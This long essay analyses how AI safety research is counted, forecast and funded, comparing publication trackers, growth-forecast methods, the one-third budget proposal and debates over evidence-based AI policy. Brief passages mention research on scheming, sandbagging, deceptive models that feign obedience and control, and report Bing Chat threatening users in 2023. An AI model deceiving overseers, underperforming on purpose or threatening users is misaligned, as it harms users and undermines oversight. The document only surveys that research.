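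The choice of conferences can't explain this. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, both studies list the same number of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and their figures for 2024 differ by one. Silva and Oduro therefore examined nearly everything in the tracker for the years both studies cover, plus papers from seven other conferences, which could only have raised their counts.

The years covered explain part of the difference. The tracker includes 2026, the year of 43% of its safety papers, while Silva and Oduro stop at 2025. The scheming counts would match if 20 of the tracker's 34 scheming papers were from 2026, which is plausible for a new topic. The counts for dangerous-capability evaluations would match only if 44 of the tracker's 55 evaluation papers were from 2026, which is much less plausible.

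Labelling is the most likely explanation for the rest. Silva and Oduro have categories for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for auditing (13 papers), which the tracker lacks. They probably put some of the tracker's dangerous-capability evaluations in those categories, and may have counted others as red-teaming. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a proposed classification of the field, places the detection of dangerous capabilities under red-teaming.

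The two counts agree much better on broad categories. The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ widely between the studies, but together the two subtopics make up 25% of the safety papers in both. Silva and Oduro group eight subtopics, including safeguards and all their kinds of evaluation, into a category that makes up 11.9% of their papers, and the tracker's equivalent subtopics make up 13.1%.

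Silva and Oduro checked their classification only at the level of broad groups. Their two language models agreed on a paper's group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. But dangerous-capability evaluations and harm evaluations belong to the same group, so their check would not show whether the models confused the two. It is safer to compare the two studies by broad categories than by the small ones, which look most like gaps.

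Silva and Oduro conclude that peer-reviewed AI safety research almost never addresses the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field. They count 28 papers, or 1.3%, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. The tracker has 101 papers on the same four subtopics, or 4.3%. Both figures are low, but they leave out a lot of work aimed at the same risks. For example, a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model may count only as interpretability. The figures therefore show only that few papers have these risks as their main subtopic, which is a narrower conclusion than Silva and Oduro's.

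### Gaps in company research

Some studies also name topics that need outside support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 through July 2024.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on human preferences and 19 were about interpretability. Two were about safety by design, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave. One was about model organisms, and none were about control or multi-agent safety.

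Before calling a low paper count a gap, Delaney and colleagues asked whether companies had reasons to do the work anyway, because it would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulations or make their products more useful. They named three topics with few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Control had no papers but is not on the list. Considering incentives helps account for unpublished research, since a company with a strong reason to study a topic may be doing so privately.

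When a category has one paper or none, a search that misses three can create an apparent gap in research. An earlier version of the study wrongly left out some relevant papers because of an error in its code, which the researchers corrected in September 2024. The counts also depend on how each category is defined. DeepMind had published on how AI systems interact with one another, but Delaney and colleagues found no DeepMind papers specifically about making those interactions safe. Their data end before safety papers at the leading conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025.

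*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that only 4% of company papers on generative AI, and 6% of university papers, deal with risks that arise once systems are in use, such as misinformation, errors in medical settings and excessive persuasion. It concludes that companies severely neglect these subjects.

The percentages come from searching titles and abstracts for short lists of keywords. The medical list consists of "hospital", "health insurance", "clinician" and their plurals, so it would miss a paper about patients or diagnosis that used none of those terms. The behavioural list includes "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "manipulation" or "companionship". Broader lists would find more papers, though probably some irrelevant ones too, so the 4% is best treated as a rough minimum.

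Comparing companies with universities is more informative, because the same keywords apply to both. With fractional counting, the study has 2.3 university papers for every company paper overall. The ratio is 6.6 for misinformation and 5.9 for medical settings, so companies do seem to publish relatively little on both. But the ratio is 1.2 for hallucinations and other errors of fact or code. Companies therefore devote about twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities do, although the study lists hallucinations among the significant gaps.

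### Why a topic may look empty

Researchers may be using other words for the topic. An analyst can check by asking specialists what they call their work and searching again with those terms. This costs little compared with a research programme.

They may also be publishing elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an online survey of the field, lists 13 papers on evaluating deception, seven on scheming and nine on sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability). These lists may overlap, and some of the papers may also have appeared at conferences. Even so, the survey lists nearly as many papers on these subjects for one year as the tracker found under scheming and deception at three conferences over eight years. The survey also leaves out security and much of the research on misuse.

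Secrecy affects some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues regard interpretability research as relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get around a system's defences. A low paper count is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in research on defences than in interpretability. Outsiders studying deployed systems would need logs that companies hold. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* recommends giving researchers access to this data, and without that access a grant might achieve very little.

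A topic can also disappear from counts of safety papers because it succeeded. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a rough count of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became standard practice and stopped being a safety topic. Someone who looked only at papers labelled as safety research could wrongly conclude that work on it had declined.

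Other topics have few papers because they are new or because progress is hard. Older keyword studies plotted each cluster by its density (the proportion of possible links within it that exist) and its centrality (how many links it has to other clusters). As ISKO explains, clusters that are low on both can be emerging or fading. Tracking them over several years helps to tell which, but shares and counts can give different impressions. Agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents should reason and act, fell from 17.6% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, which they describe as almost disappearing. The number of papers barely changed, from six out of 34 to seven or eight out of 1,282, while the rest of the field grew. The counts can't show whether more money would have produced more results or whether the problems are too difficult.

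A topic is more likely to be neglected if it is scarce in several collections that use different definitions, and if nobody with the means to study it has much reason to. Of the topics here, model organisms come closest to being neglected, with five or fewer papers in each of the three counts. However, the two conference counts overlap, and some of this work may be filed under deception or published only online. Delaney and colleagues say their study can't identify good funding opportunities on its own, because it doesn't assess how promising each line of research is or who is best placed to do it.

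## Forecasts of which research topics will grow

Topic counts and maps describe published research. Some analysts use the same records to predict which topics will grow next, so that funders can act before a topic becomes crowded. This is reasonable because growth in research often persists for a few years. A promising method attracts researchers, who recruit students, who then publish on it too.

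### How a growth forecast works

The analyst chooses a forecast year and defines a surge, such as a tripling of a topic's yearly papers within three years. A model scores each topic using features known in the forecast year, such as the age of its papers and its recent growth, and flags the topics with high scores. Three years later, the analyst checks which topics surged. Precision is the share of flagged topics that surged, and recall is the share of surging topics that the model flagged.

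High precision is difficult because surges are rare. If 1% of 10,000 topics will surge, and a method catches half of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, then only 50 of the 248 topics it flags will surge, or about 20%.

| | Will surge | Will not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,702 | 9,752 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 248 flags are right, or about one in five. The method classifies 97.5% of topics correctly, which is lower than the 99% it would score by flagging nothing.

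Analysts usually test their forecasting methods on past data rather than wait three years for results. For example, they might make forecasts from data up to 2014 and check them against data from 2017. The test is fair only if they built the model without using data from after 2014. Otherwise the model may fit one-off events in those years, such as a popular software release, and forecast later years badly.

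Later information can also enter old records. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, first built their research clusters when the commercial database Scopus held 2.17 million papers from 2012. Later updates raised that year's total to 2.42 million, so a test of a 2012 forecast on the newer data uses papers that a forecaster at the time lacked. Later information can affect the clusters too, because later citations help determine which papers are grouped together.

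### Forecasts from research clusters

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FUSE to detect emerging technologies two to five years ahead. Its managers struggled to define a good forecast. After consulting potential users, they borrowed a standard from weather forecasting, where a storm warning three days ahead is right about one time in three and forecasters catch about half of all storms. The critical success index (CSI) combines the two:

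CSI = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags + missed surges)

With one correct flag, two false ones and one missed storm, the index is 25%.

Klavans and colleagues, one of whom had been FUSE's founding manager, applied this standard to roughly 100,000 clusters covering all of science. They called a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by at least 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to three years after the forecast. This threshold is fairly low, equivalent to about 10% more papers a year, or a third more after three years. By comparison, ETO's count of AI safety articles grew by about 33% a year.

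The forecasts use four of the ten predictors tested: how recently a cluster of papers peaked, how young its papers were, whether its authors had begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals. In forecasts from 2014, 43% of the computing clusters predicted to grow exceptionally did so (precision), compared with 5% of all computing clusters. The forecasts identified 65% of the computing clusters that grew exceptionally (recall). Eight of the ten top-ranked computing clusters grew as predicted, including those on software-defined networks and the internet of things. In the field that includes law, economics and political science, precision was only 20%.

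These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Klavans and colleagues fitted the four weights to outcomes from 2013 and 2014 and then reported accuracy for 2014, though this overlap probably made little difference with so few weights and so many clusters. They also set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of clusters that later surged, which a real forecaster would not know in advance. The method reached the 25% standard only after they dropped clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, a cutoff that can exclude new topics because they start small.

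A much simpler rule is to flag every cluster that is currently at its peak share. By their figures, this rule would have caught 82% of the surges among the larger clusters in 2013, with a precision of 18% and a CSI of 17%. The full method did better, but most of its skill came from the tendency of growing clusters to keep growing.

Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts from 2018 for a group of AI applications, including image captioning and few-shot learning (learning from a few examples). They planned to score the forecasts once data through 2021 were available, but no published score appears to exist. Boyack and Klavans (2022) released test data for a revised method in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, but the forecast year was 2016, not 2018.

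### How the forecasts turned out

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, used the method to examine six public funders. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and identified 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI. The model forecast extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for 161 of these clusters, or 27%.

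Rahkovsky and colleagues then looked at the clusters in which each funder supported more than its usual share of papers. The model had flagged 36% of the European Research Council's clusters, 35% of the US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) and 22% of the European Commission's. They concluded that the funders, all of which claim to support risky research, backed fast-growing areas only slightly more often than chance would predict.

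Their forecasts had already scored below the weather standard in tests on 2014 through 2019, with an average CSI of 17% for all clusters and 19% for AI. The AI score ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm has a random element and produced different AI clusters on each run. Rahkovsky and colleagues had also used the weights from the 2020 study without refitting them, even though they had replaced one of the four predictors.

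The model did worse in use. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the model's flags proved right. ETO also reports that extreme-growth clusters make up less than 9% of the data for its replacement model. If the share was also close to 9% for the old forecasts, a flagged cluster was barely more likely to surge than one picked at random. If it was 3%, a flagged cluster was about three times as likely to surge. Either way, the comparison of funders loses most of its meaning, because it ranks them by their presence in clusters that mostly did not surge.

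ETO gives no separate result for the 161 AI clusters. An outsider would struggle to produce one because ETO redefined all its clusters in 2025, using text similarity as well as citations, so many of the original clusters may have no exact match among the new ones.

The replacement is a neural network with 141 features, which now makes forecasts for 2026 through 2028. ETO reports large gains in predictive power, but it tested the network on clusters held back from training, not on years held back. If the release of ChatGPT made many language clusters grow at once, the network could learn this from the training clusters and then predict it correctly in the others. The test therefore can't show how well the network will forecast growth in a year with a new unexpected event.

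### A 2026 forecast for AI topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. It argues that many AI topics stay small for years and then surge across several conferences within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had language-model keywords through 2022, but the count rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning instead grew steadily, at about the same rate as the conferences.

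Their early-warning signature flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its yearly papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied these conditions to 223 topics as of 2022 and defined a surge as at least three times the 2022 count in any year through 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, of which 19 surged (27% precision), and missed 11 of the 30 surges (63% recall). Overall, 13.5% of the 223 topics surged, but only 7% of the unflagged topics did, so the signature has some predictive value. One of the missed topics was interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the first condition.

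The test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data from 2017 through 2021, but they based the conditions on five past cases. Two of those cases, large language models and a graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, surged in the test years. They also defined a surge by raw paper counts. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic's count could triple if its share of papers rose by about a third.

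The result also depends heavily on surges being common. The signature wrongly flagged 27% of the topics that did not surge. If only 1% of topics surged and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 43 flagged topics would surge.

The signature flags 126 topics for 2026 through 2028. The table shows six of the strongest candidates and the yearly count each would need to meet the study's definition of a surge.

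| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers needed in one year by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 300 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Agents based on language models | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| World models | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model look up documents before it answers, and world models predict how an environment will change. If the forecasts keep their 27% precision, about 34 of the 126 topics will surge. A forecast can be confirmed as early as 2026, but it can't be judged wrong until the 2028 proceedings appear.

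Khanbayov and Kurban flag some topics late for an early warning. They flag retrieval-augmented generation, for example, but also describe it as the dominant design for business uses of AI. They suggest that research on reasoning could reach 500 or more papers a year by 2027, but 500 would not meet their own definition of a surge.

### Why growth is a poor guide to grants

Even a perfect growth forecast would predict only the number of papers, not whether they were correct or useful, or whether they would have appeared without the funder's money. A topic can grow because it is important, because its experiments are cheap, or because a popular tool has made papers easy to write. Rahkovsky and colleagues point out that Japan has reason to fund research on elder-care robots regardless of how fast that research is growing. Two sensible funders could also respond to the same forecast in opposite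 ways, one by funding the growing field and the other by leaving it to others.

One remedy is to forecast something closer to what the funder wants. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* uses similar features, including recent growth and the age of references, to forecast the development of new treatments. AI safety has no equally clear outcome to forecast, because there is no record of the disasters that research prevented.

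Funders can also make a forecast come true. Suppose a cluster produces 100 papers a year and must produce about 134 a year three years later for its growth to count as exceptional. If a funder responds to a forecast of exceptional growth by paying for 20 projects that each produce two papers a year, the cluster reaches 140. The forecast then counts as correct even if the topic would not have grown otherwise. Researchers who describe their existing work in the forecast topic's terms would have the same effect.

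Large funders could do this without intending to. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that about a quarter of all papers in the 600 AI clusters acknowledge China's main science foundation. The study does not establish whether funders start waves of research or join them. Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers to pick topics that meet conditions much like those of the signature. If many follow the advice, the 2028 results will partly reflect how widely it was read. A funder could guard against this by keeping some forecasts sealed and comparing flagged topics that it funded with similar ones that it did not.

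### Hiring and monitoring

Forecasts are easier to defend where a false alarm does little harm. In the example of 10,000 topics, an office that spent a day reading about each flagged topic would find a surging one every five days on average, compared with every 100 days if it chose topics at random. Four wasted days of reading are a small loss in exchange for early notice, but misdirecting four research programmes would be a much larger one.

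Hiring falls in between, because people can change topics. Klavans and colleagues describe how a scalable way of making graphene, discovered in 2004, drew researchers from neighbouring subjects such as carbon nanotubes. An institute that hires someone with broad skills near a flagged topic keeps most of the benefit of the hire if the forecast is wrong.

In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) argue that data cannot predict scientific revolutions but can help experts keep up. They selected clusters of AI research that included work linked to the US Department of Defense and showed them to AI researchers who knew the department well. The researchers were largely unfamiliar with one fast-growing cluster, on forging images and detecting forgeries, but saw its relevance to disinformation. They also noticed that several robotics clusters together could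 matter for drones.

Large language models were missing from the list, partly because papers lag behind discoveries, but the researchers noticed the gap. The researchers with the widest professional networks found the exercise least useful. Probasco and Schoeberl chose clusters by recent growth and citations from other clusters, without using the growth forecasts that were also available. The workshop therefore supports using publication data for monitoring, but whether forecasts add value remains untested.

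### Government forecasting programmes

NSF's Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO) is the closest thing today to a funder's forecasting programme. NSF launched it in 2023 with $30 million to build data and models that describe the past and future capabilities, production and use of particular technologies. These outcomes are closer to what governments care about than paper counts are. NSF later announced awards to five recipients worth up to $51.4 million over five years.

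NSF's call for proposals, *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)*, is now marked as archived, but at least some of the funded work continues. *APTO* (2025), a researcher's web page, describes work since September 2025 on predicting how technologies evolve and how knowledge becomes products. APTO pays people to develop forecasting methods, but no public record appears to show NSF using an APTO forecast to award a grant.

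The US National Institutes of Health has also shown interest. Its office for research portfolio analysis has public code, *predictivebreakthroughs*, written for a study on predicting breakthroughs in biomedicine. ETO says people in government consult its map, which includes the growth forecasts, when making decisions about research planning and national security, but it does not say which decisions or whether the forecasts affected them.

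## From few papers to a funding or regulatory decision

Campaigners for AI safety can argue that the field needs more money because few papers concern it, which is a simpler argument than one based on growth forecasts. Opponents of regulation can argue from the same shortage that there is too little published evidence to regulate yet.

### How 1–3% came to stand beside one-third

In October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit in Britain, a group of researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a Nobel laureate (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) based the demand on the stakes and described a third as comparable to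 spending on capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. The paper stated that far less went into safety than into capabilities, but gave no count of papers.

The count first appeared in 2024, when the journal Science published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which put safety at an estimated 1–3% of AI publications. Bengio and colleagues cited Toner and Acharya's study of research clusters and ETO's Almanac, which they had consulted that February. The demand for a third stayed the same, and neither version calculates it from the share of papers. IDAIS (2023), a statement from a series of international dialogues on AI safety, asked both developers and governments for at least a third, and its passage on spending gives no count of papers.

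The low end of the range is a rough estimate. Toner and Acharya divided the 15,197 papers in their eight clusters by the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters that were mostly about AI, and got 0.8%. By their estimates of how many papers in each cluster were relevant, only about 12,500 concerned safety, or 0.7% of the total. But the study covered just three kinds of safety research and probably missed many relevant papers in other clusters. It also left out a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, because most of it was not technical.

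ETO put the share at 2% in April 2024. Neither source seems to have published a 3% figure, so the upper end was presumably an allowance for error. Ashwin Acharya, who wrote the cluster study with one coauthor, also signed the call for a third, so the group had good access to the study's caveats. A short policy article has little room for them, and the word "estimated" had to stand in for most of them.

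The two figures are also shares of different things. The 1–3% is a share of the world's AI papers, including those from hospitals and engineering departments. The one-third target is a share of what companies and public funders spend on AI research, and it covers ethics as well as safety. Even a perfect count of safety papers would not show how far these budgets are from the target.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* similarly went from reporting the low paper count to discussing the US government's efforts, including a new AI Safety Institute and a pilot programme to give researchers computing power. It judged these efforts far too small compared with the supercomputers companies were building. That comparison is more useful to a funder than the paper count because funders can buy computing power.

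Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows what a calculation would involve. Gan models an AI company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and asks whether computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research or from serving customers. The answer depends mainly on how long a cut to capability research delays progress, how much the extra computing power improves safety, and how much value is assigned to customer services. The model does not use a count of papers. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period when AI overtakes the best human experts, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these numbers as the results of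 assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones.

### The funding argument and its first premise

Anyone who argues from a small share of papers to a larger budget relies on four premises:

1. Safety's share of papers tracks its share of research effort.
2. That effort is below the level at which more of it would still be worth the cost.
3. More money would produce useful work.
4. Funders can direct the money to that work.

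The first premise assumes that papers in different subjects cost about the same. Suppose 2% of AI papers are about safety. If the average safety paper costs three times as much as other AI papers, safety gets 5.8% of the money. If it costs a third as much, safety gets 0.7%.

A comparison of two subjects in AI ethics shows that such differences can be large. In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) collected papers on the rights and moral status of robots and papers on reducing bias in AI systems, then counted the grants and policy documents linked to each group.

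| | Robot rights and moral status | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Grants, including repeats | 1,591 | 4,467 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Different grants per 100 papers | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 papers | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Bias research has three times as many grants per paper and seven times as many policy documents, but a funder who saw only the first row would think the subjects had similar support. The gap in grants lasted for most of the period and narrowed in the final year, when funding for bias research fell from its peak.

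Karthikeyan and Boudourides interpret this as a "blind spot" because scholars write as much about hypothetical machine suffering as about documented harm to people, although institutions take harm to people more seriously. They also say that research on harm to people is comparatively underfunded, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly threefold lead in grants. Funders may instead already prefer bias research, and philosophy papers may need little funding. A philosopher on a university salary may have no grant to report, while a team that tests hiring software needs data and programmers. The study counts grants but not their value, so it can't show how much money either subject received.

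Defenders of the first premise can reply that safety's share of papers need only roughly match its share of spending. If safety makes up 2% of AI papers, it could account for a third of spending only if each safety paper cost about 25 times as much as other AI papers. Even at 8%, each would have to cost nearly six times as much. The estimate that 3.4% of staff at four leading companies work on safety also suggests a small share. Unpublished work makes all these figures uncertain, but companies are probably more secretive about capability research than about safety research. The premise is therefore accurate enough to support the claim that safety receives much less than a third of spending, but not to set a budget.

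### Neglectedness in numbers

The second premise concerns neglectedness. Funders look for neglected problems because the first researchers to study a problem can take the most promising questions, and later money buys less. A common simplification is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit:

benefit = k × ln(resources)

value of an extra dollar = k / resources

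Here k stands for the importance of the problem and how readily research can solve it. Suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on AI research. If safety receives 2% of this, or $200 million, an extra dollar is worth k divided by 200 million. If it receives 8%, or $800 million, the dollar is worth a quarter as much. A funder who believes the share is 2% when it is 8% therefore overstates the value of a small grant fourfold.

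The mistake matters less for large sums, because a large sum would itself use up the best opportunities.

| Extra money for safety | Benefit if safety now gets $200 million | Benefit if safety now gets $800 million | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0050k | 0.0012k | 4 times |
| $600 million | 1.39k | 0.56k | 2.5 times |
| Enough to reach a third of the $10 billion | 2.81k | 1.43k | 2 times |

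The size of the error also depends on the choice of curve. If benefits grew with the square root of resources, the error for a small grant would be twofold instead of fourfold. The logarithmic formula also breaks down for nearly empty topics, where it implies that the next dollar is almost infinitely valuable. Three researchers with no shared tests or data may get very little done until more people join them, so an extra dollar could be worth more to a field of 30 than to a field of three.

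Quoting 2% is not always the fourfold mistake, because the 2% describes all AI research from 2017 through 2022 under a broad definition, while the 8% describes two leading conferences in 2026 under a narrow one. A funder has to decide which problem it wants to solve before counting the effort aimed at that problem. A broad count can make loss of control look less neglected than it is. For example, Toner and Acharya found that much of the work in their reward-learning clusters seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to individual users, and they called the subject an awkward fit for AI safety.

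Neglectedness in this formula also depends on the amount spent on safety, not on safety's share of all AI research spending. If both safety spending and total spending double, safety's share stays the same, but an extra dollar for safety is worth half as much. The best argument for using a share is that safety has to keep up with capabilities. If more powerful systems create new dangers, k grows with capability spending, and a fixed share makes more sense than a fixed sum. Bengio and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they compare their proposed one-third share with spending on capabilities and warn that safety is falling behind. This argument depends on a view about the danger, so it would still hold if safety's share of papers were 8% instead of 2%.

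### What more money would buy

Bengio and colleagues support the third premise with a list of unsolved problems. People need better ways to oversee systems that can exploit weaknesses in tests, to understand how models work inside, and to find dangerous abilities before release. Future models might also learn to feign obedience. Bengio and colleagues argue that several of these problems are unlikely to go away as models become more capable. The list is good evidence that useful work remains, but whether money would get it done depends on what is holding researchers back.

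If a lack of computing power is holding researchers back, grants that pay only salaries may do little to help. Semafor argued that safety researchers who want to use the largest machines will have to work for the companies that own them. A university team with a modest grant could still study small models, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large ones.

Some safety work may also speed up capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce harm and make the model more useful. Gan notes that outsiders can detect computing power fairly easily but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. This is a serious problem for a spending rule such as the one-third rule, because a company could meet it partly with work it would have done anyway.

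Defenders can answer that research funding always involves failures and that the possible gain justifies many of them. This is a fair defense of a portfolio of varied grants, but it gives less support to a sudden 17-fold increase, from 2% to a third of a fixed budget, because the supply of experienced supervisors cannot grow that fast.

### The cost of moving scientists

The fourth premise is that researchers will move to the topics funders want studied. The best evidence comes from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own subjects, but it also invites proposals on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. It typically sets aside $2–3 million for each invitation.

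*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) examines which scientists applied for NIH funding and what they published before and after. Better scientists win more often, so instead of simply comparing winners with losers, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

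Myers estimated the price of a change in direction from the money on offer, the similarity between each scientist's earlier work and the requested topic, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist who applies for a grant on a distant topic shows that the possible award is worth the trouble of switching. Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in research direction, more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. In the abstract of an earlier draft, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers described a change of one standard deviation as small and put its cost at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding.

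Targeted funding can be a good investment even when switching costs are high. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than cover the cost. An earlier draft had found that the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research were about equal. The case for targeting is therefore stronger in the later version, but it depends on which scientists apply.

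The findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to fund research topics with few papers. According to the American Economic Association, Myers found that scientists responded much more to funding calls close to their current work. The topics with the fewest papers have the fewest scientists in related areas, so they are likely to be the most expensive to develop. Because the effects of funding fade, a short programme may also produce a burst of papers without a lasting field.

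AI safety may be cheaper to enter than a new branch of biomedicine, because machine learning researchers can often use the same skills and software on a safety problem without rebuilding a laboratory. The conference tracker's count of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, which suggests that many researchers moved without anything like $4 million each, although some may only have changed how they described their work. But AI researchers can also turn down a grant for a very well-paid company job. Nobody seems to have repeated Myers's study for AI, so a funder should treat the dollar figures only as a warning that the cost could be large. It could also avoid some of the switching costs by funding doctoral students, who have not yet settled into a subject.

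### When a lack of evidence becomes a reason to wait

People can also cite a shortage of research as a reason not to regulate. In 2024 several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the opposition and the veto as examples of a demand for evidence that can make evidence harder to get.

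A lack of evidence for a risk is a better reason to think the risk is absent when research was likely to detect it. Suppose a regulator gives a risk a 20% chance of being real. If existing research had a 90% chance of detecting a real risk and found nothing, the chance that the risk is real falls to 2.4%. If the research had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the chance falls only to 18.4%. A low count of papers on a risk suggests that few people have looked for it. The low count therefore weakens the argument that a lack of evidence means safety, but it is not a reason to raise the estimate above the original 20%.

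Casper and colleagues give several reasons why published research could miss a real danger. One is that companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Another is that some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still describe that group in subtly different terms.

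Other dangers have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. The engineers' warnings contained information that was missing from the flight record.

Casper and colleagues also worry about industry influence. They compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can abuse such calls, but the dangers of tobacco, acid rain, ozone loss and climate change were all real. A fair test would also include feared dangers that never appeared, and the cost of any rules governments adopted against them.

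The article they criticise most directly is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are costly or hard to reverse. It also called on researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The case for both requests is strong, because a rule based on a wrong guess may impose large costs and fail to reduce the real danger, and a model that only repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger.

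Casper and colleagues object that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that existing reports could satisfy them. They also point out that five of the article's authors had company affiliations it did not list. But the article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, so its authors were not asking governments simply to wait.

The two sides have much in common. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, and they distinguish rules about process, such as documentation, from rules about what companies may build. In 2025, several researchers who had written the earlier article urged governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to reveal more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers legally. This time they disclosed some of their company ties. They also acknowledged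 that tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty and that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society exposed.

People still disagree about where the burden of proof should fall when a rule would restrict development. A low paper count cannot settle that disagreement, but it does support modest rules that help people find out more, since these do relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Justifying a ban, a licensing system or years of inaction requires an argument about the danger itself.

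### Asking experts instead

To set priorities without counting papers, funders can ask specialists to agree on a list. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents such a list for AI safety research. Its priorities include specifying what a system should do, verifying that it does it, monitoring systems in use, and helping society withstand failures. ETO's count excludes indirect effects, so it would miss much of the research on the last of these.

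A consensus depends heavily on who takes part. Six of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee had also signed the call for a third of research budgets. They may be right both times, but a funder should not treat the two documents as independent support for spending more. People also agree most easily on a long list, but a funder with a limited budget still has to choose among its items.

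Expert surveys can reach more people and let them disagree in private, but they have a sampling problem. If a funder invites people who have published safety papers, interpretability researchers will have the most votes, because their subject is the largest in both conference counts. The survey would then reproduce the pattern in the publication data it was meant to replace. Asking respondents to rank topics other than their own, or giving each subfield equal weight, would reduce this bias.

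The most direct method is to read proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can do this and also measured how often human experts agree. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

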